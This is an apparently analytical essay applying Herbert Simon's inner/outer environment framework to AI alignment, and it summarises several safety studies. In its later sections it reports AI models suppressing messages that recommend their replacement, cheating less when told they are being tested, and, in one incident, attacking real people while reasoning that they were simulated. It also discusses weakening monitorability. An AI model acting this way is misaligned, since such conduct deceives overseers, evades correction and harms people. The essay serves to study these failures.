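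Pay and supervision are roughly like a training objective, and the goal an employee comes to hold is like a learned objective. The two goals can differ even when the employee is loyal. Simon noted that the same person may identify with a section, a department or the whole company at different times. Someone devoted to a department could competently pursue the wrong goal, meeting every departmental target while damaging the company.

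The parallel weakens on the question of where loyalty comes from. Simon argued that evolution favours docile people, meaning those who readily accept information and advice from their group and so can learn that a hot stove burns without touching it. The group can then "tax" this docility by also persuading them to do things that help the group but reduce their own fitness. Docile people remain fitter than others as long as the tax reduces their fitness by less than docility increases it. An employer can therefore draw on a disposition that people already have, whereas a training procedure that starts from arbitrary parameter values has to produce any such disposition itself.

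In chapter 6, on social planning, Simon warned planners that the members of an organisation or society are designers too, and will try to use the system for their own ends. Kroes, Franssen and colleagues, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed that the boundary of an engineering system should include anything that the system needs for its intended function and that somebody might design. For civil aviation, this means counting human agents and social institutions as parts of the system.

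If we apply their rule to Simon's scheme, the inner environment of an aviation system contains pilots with their own intentions. But those intentions existed before anyone designed the system. Inner alignment is about a goal that the design process itself produces without the designers choosing it, so neither the loyal employee nor the pilot is an example.

### Where the designer's intention enters

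Outer alignment depends on what the designers want, and philosophers of technology have examined how designers' intentions relate to artifacts. Kroes, in *Technical Artefacts*, holds that artifacts have a dual nature, as physical constructions and as things with functions that depend on human intentions. Robert Farrell and Cliff Hooker combine this account with Simon's in *The Simon-Kroes model of technical artifacts* to examine whether science differs in kind from design. They argue that anyone who accepts the model must also accept that the sciences produce technical artifacts in much the same way as designers do. Galle and Kroes reply in *Science and design* that they find the arguments unconvincing. In the dual-nature account, intention comes from the people who make and use an artifact, and there is no separate term for a goal of the artifact's own.

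In *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program*, Vaesen (2011) accepts that artifacts have both a physical and an intentional side but objects that Kroes and others reduce the intentional side to function. Makers have other aims that also affect an artifact's structure. In the 1980s the British company W&T Avery redesigned a shop scale to make it easier to manufacture. The new scale did the same job with four main components instead of eight, and workers could add every part from above. Vaesen also cites an estimate that Microsoft released Windows 95 with more than 13,000 defects that it planned to fix later, because reaching the market early was profitable.

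This complicates outer alignment, because a training objective could match the programmers' intended goal perfectly and still serve users badly if the programmers mainly wanted an early release. It does not bring the scheme closer to inner alignment, however, because although Avery wanted a cheaper scale, the scale had no goals of its own.

Another of Vaesen's cases resembles the forgotten calcium. In the 1920s a Dr Geyser developed the Tricho System, which removed unwanted hair by directing X-rays at the client's face for four minutes, often once a week for several months. It worked, but it also caused skin cancer. Vaesen argues against adding "safely" to the description of its function, because there is no end to the things a razor should not do: it should not electrocute anyone, make as much noise as an airplane, or teleport whatever it touches. Designers can add a calcium requirement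 once they think of it, but they cannot list every harm in advance, and neither can anyone who writes a training objective.

Simon raised a deeper difficulty in chapter 6. In smaller jobs, such as designing a house, professional roles settle who the architect's client is. In planning for a city or a whole society, the client is much less clear, and the people affected want different things. Their goals may also change as the work proceeds. Simon compared long-term design to painting in oils, where each new patch of colour changes the pattern on the canvas and gives the painter new aims. He thought that what we call final goals are really criteria for choosing the conditions we leave to our successors.

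The standard definition of outer alignment assumes that the purpose is settled before anyone writes the training objective, much as the diet problem assumes a known list of nutritional requirements. If Simon was right about large designs, an objective that matched its designers' purpose at the start could stop matching it later, even if no one made a mistake. He advised planners to leave future decision-makers as many alternatives as possible and to avoid irreversible commitments.

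## How has Simon's framing been applied to AI, and what does it add?

*Towards a Philosophy of Science of the Artificial* appears to be the fullest application of Simon's two environments to AI. The essay, whose latest reference dates from 2023, starts from the choice between several ways of building more general AI systems that remain possible. This range of options parallels Simon's advice to keep alternatives open.

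Its author illustrates this with trains. Someone travelling from London to Paris rarely cares what type of train it is, because every type does the same job. The differences start to matter when the surroundings change in a way the designers did not prepare for. The author applies the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with broad problem-solving ability. "AGI" describes a function, so machine learning, symbolic programs or some undiscovered method might all produce it. A monolithic AGI might be hard for people to interpret, while a system of many agents might be prone to collusion. The choice of method could therefore affect safety even if the results looked alike in ordinary use.

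This is a faithful use of Simon, but AI safety is only an illustration in an essay about the philosophy of science. The author argues against scientific realism, the view that scientific theories are approximately true. A realist can describe AI research as the gradual discovery of what AGI really is, but this leaves out the researchers' part in deciding which kind of AGI comes to exist. The author prefers pragmatism, which treats science as something people do for a purpose and from within a particular history. The essay contains no evidence about monolithic or distributed systems, and the author grants that nobody yet properly understands how the methods differ in safety.

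The essay never mentions inner or outer alignment. A companion essay on the same website separates the problem of specifying a goal from goal misgeneralization and cites Hubinger and colleagues, but doesn't mention Simon. Comparing methods is also too coarse for inner alignment, because the same training program could produce an agent that seeks doors or one that seeks red things.

### Looser links

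"Machine Behaviour", a 2019 review by Iyad Rahwan and co-authors, opens with a quotation from Simon's book. The review's premise is that scientists should study AI systems in their own right, even though engineers made them. Petter Holme, a computational social scientist, objects in his 2021 blog post *Minds, Machines and Herbert Simon* that Rahwan and his co-authors seem to read "artificial" in today's sense, as in "artificial intelligence", and not in Simon's broader sense of "man-made". Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, add that readers often miss Simon's call to investigate how people design and actually use artifacts, as well as what the artifacts do.

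Holme also distrusts the biological analogies common in this field, including in the review. He argues that calling social media bots an "ecosystem" gains nothing unless researchers can import results or methods from ecology. Simon was less wary of biology, since he explained the white fur of Arctic animals and the prices of firms in the same way. But Holme's standard is a good one, and it also applies to Simon's framing, which is useful in AI only if it yields a method or a result.

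Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to the vocabulary of alignment. It describes systems in which a slow but reliable "outer" loss, such as death or bankruptcy, trains and constrains a fast learner that uses an "inner" loss, which may be misguided. A company that learned only from whether it went bankrupt would get one bit of feedback for millions or billions of decisions, too little to identify its mistakes. Learning faster requires a more informative inner loss, and the outer loss eventually eliminates learners whose inner losses mislead them.

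Gwern's account resembles Hubinger and colleagues' analogy with evolution. In both, one optimization process produces another with a different aim. But Gwern treats the outer loss as the ground truth, whereas outer alignment concerns whether the training objective is right. Neither the outer loss nor the inner one is an environment in Simon's sense. The Simon passage that Gwern quotes is about organisations. In it, a visitor from Mars sees firms as large green areas joined by red lines representing market transactions, and wonders why anyone calls this a market economy.

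### Where an AI agent ends

An AI agent consists of a language model and software that lets it act. It usually has a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys it), a memory of earlier work, and tools such as a web browser. To apply Simon's scheme, we have to decide which of these belong to the artifact.

Wu and Or (2025), in the position paper *Towards Open Complex Human—AI Agents Collaboration System*, use what they call Simon's interface-oriented view to decide when a modified AI agent is still the same agent. The question arises because engineers can replace an agent's memory, tools or language model, like the planks of the Ship of Theseus. Wu and Or treat all the modules behind one coherent interface as a single artifact, which remains the same agent as long as that interface and its capacity to control or be controlled stay coherent. A module that outsiders can access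 directly belongs to the environment.

They express this as a Petri net, a diagram in which "places" hold tokens and "transitions" take tokens from some places and put them in others. Every place and transition has one owner, which may be an agent, a human or the environment. A boundary is a transition between places with different owners, and by default it belongs to whoever supplies the input. For example, an email agent would own the step that turns a draft in its memory into a message on the network, and its user would own the step that puts a new request into that memory.

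The scheme shows who controls each exchange, which helps with supervision. However, it is a poor guide to alignment, because an engineer could swap in a language model with a different learned objective and the result would still count as the same agent if the interface stayed coherent. Wu and Or also repeat Simon's view that the inner environment is relatively simple, which is hard to defend for a network with billions of parameters.

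Kroes and colleagues draw a much wider boundary, counting as part of the system anything that its function needs and that somebody can design. They also object to Simon's treatment of the sundial. They argue that a sunny climate does not turn a stick and its shadow into a sundial, because that takes people who want to tell the time. An artifact's relevant surroundings therefore always include human action.

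If we apply these rules to an AI agent, along with Simon's decision to count a person's memories as part of the outer environment, they give conflicting answers about whether nearly every part is inner or outer.

| Part of the agent | Simon's treatment of memory | Wu and Or | Kroes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | Mostly outside, as learned information | Inside | Inside |
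| System prompt | Outside | Depends on who can access it | Inside |
| Private memory | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Person who approves its actions | Outside | Separate owner | Inside, if the function needs approval |

Simon's rule that memory belongs to the outer environment fits trained networks poorly. Nearly everything a trained network has learned, including any learned objective, is in its parameters, so the rule would leave little in the inner environment except the network's architecture. Anyone who uses Simon's scheme to discuss inner alignment has to drop that rule.

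Kroes and colleagues warn that when people draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings to suit their purpose, it tends to follow the existing division of labour, which may itself be the problem. A company that trains a model can treat a customer's system prompt as part of the surroundings, while the customer who wrote it treats it as part of the product. If the model and the prompt are each harmless but cause damage together, both companies could regard the failure as outside their own system.

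### Changing the surroundings

The boundary also affects how to read experiments. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how features of a model's surroundings affect its unsanctioned behaviour, meaning things it does on its own initiative that people would disapprove of.

The researchers built 11 simulated settings, most of them workplaces. In one, a user asks an assistant to send an email opposing an urgent decision to buy computer chips, and the unsanctioned act is not sending it. In another, an assistant picks out important messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI. They varied 12 factors independently. Six were "strategic", meaning they bear on whether misbehaviour would help the model achieve a goal. These included a conflict between its goals and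 those of humans, a threat to replace it, and whether the misbehaviour would work. The non-strategic factors included the date, the amount of irrelevant material and instructions to act independently.

The researchers collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, the newest of which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They then fitted the equation

odds of unsanctioned behaviour = exp(b + c<sub>1</sub>(F<sub>1</sub>) + … + c<sub>12</sub>(F<sub>12</sub>)),

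where F<sub>1</sub> to F<sub>12</sub> are the factors, each c is the effect of one factor, and b is a baseline for the model and setting. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 5% to about 10%, or a rate of 33% to about 50%.

They studied changes in the rate of interference because a single rate has too many explanations. A model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown may care little about survival, or it may just avoid interfering with any procedure people have set up. Comparing cases where interference would and would not change the outcome helps distinguish these explanations. Simon reasoned the same way about clocks and bridges.

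To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers calculated

strategic share = (A − B + C) / 2C,

where A is the improvement in the equation's fit from the strategic factors alone, B the improvement from the non-strategic factors alone, and C the improvement from all 12. If A were 30, B 20 and C 50, the share would be 60%. The actual share was slightly over half on average, and most of the 17 models with enough data fell between 30% and 70%. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

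Simon's method of prediction, which starts from a system's goal and its surroundings, therefore seems to work only in part. Whether the misbehaviour would succeed had little effect, which counts against the method more directly, because this should affect a system that misbehaves for the sake of the consequences. The researchers caution that their cues about success were often subtle and that they don't know what the models believed. They also say that dividing the factors into strategic and non-strategic is a judgement call. For example, they count obeying an instruction as non-strategic, but it would be a rational choice for a model whose goal is to obey.

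The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling it not to act in ways humans would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. Three of these four are instructions. The study shows how strongly surroundings affect behaviour if the system prompt is part of the outer environment. If the prompt is part of the artifact, much of the data instead shows the effects of modifying the artifact.

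The study provides less evidence about learned objectives. More capable models tended to react more to goal conflict, especially the Claude 4.5 models. In the chip-buying scenario, though, these models often held back the email to ask the user for clarification, which may have been reasonable caution. The first versions of the settings typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers revised them until some appeared. They tested the revisions on random combinations of factors to avoid favouring any one explanation, but they don't know how well the results carry over to more natural settings.

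### Tests that a model can recognise

Simon thought that severe demands reveal an artifact's inner environment, which is a good argument for testing AI models in difficult situations. But unlike a bridge in a load test, an AI model may detect that it is being evaluated. Alignment evaluations check whether a model follows its intended goals. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, for instance, Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four advanced models the chance to sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed sabotage.

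cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates recognising a test from behaving differently because of it. When the AI company Anthropic audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored high for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A high score requires signals from inside the network that connect the awareness to an actual choice. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The figure also leaves open how often the model suspects a test in real use. A model that suspected one everywhere could not use the suspicion to tell tests from real work.

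*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a sister model, Claude Fable 5.2, in a test environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line to the prompt, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7% but barely changed Fable 5.1's, which fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the experiment told the models about the test rather than letting them notice it themselves. Even so, if Fable 5.2 recognises a test, its results could make it look much more honest than it is.

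Making a test more demanding can also make it easier for a model to recognise, a problem engineers don't have when they put more weight on a bridge. A sharp conflict with users can be a clue because models are more likely to meet one in an evaluation than in deployment. When Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues applied their method to the Claude 4.5 models' remarks about being tested, they found that goal conflict raised the odds of such remarks, but at most about doubled them.

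Models can also be wrong about what environment they are in. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unrelated to its task during a UK AISI cybersecurity test. In simulated reruns, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The investigators recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

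When a model has recognised that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will act elsewhere, though bad behaviour still counts against it. Simon's scheme needs an addition to cover such cases, because the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its surroundings as well as on the surroundings themselves. Højmark and colleagues used this dependence when they changed o3's beliefs about its grader.

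Developers can also monitor models in real use, often by having another language model read an agent's actions and written reasoning. This avoids having to stage a convincing test, but it works only if the actions or reasoning reveal what the agent is doing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.
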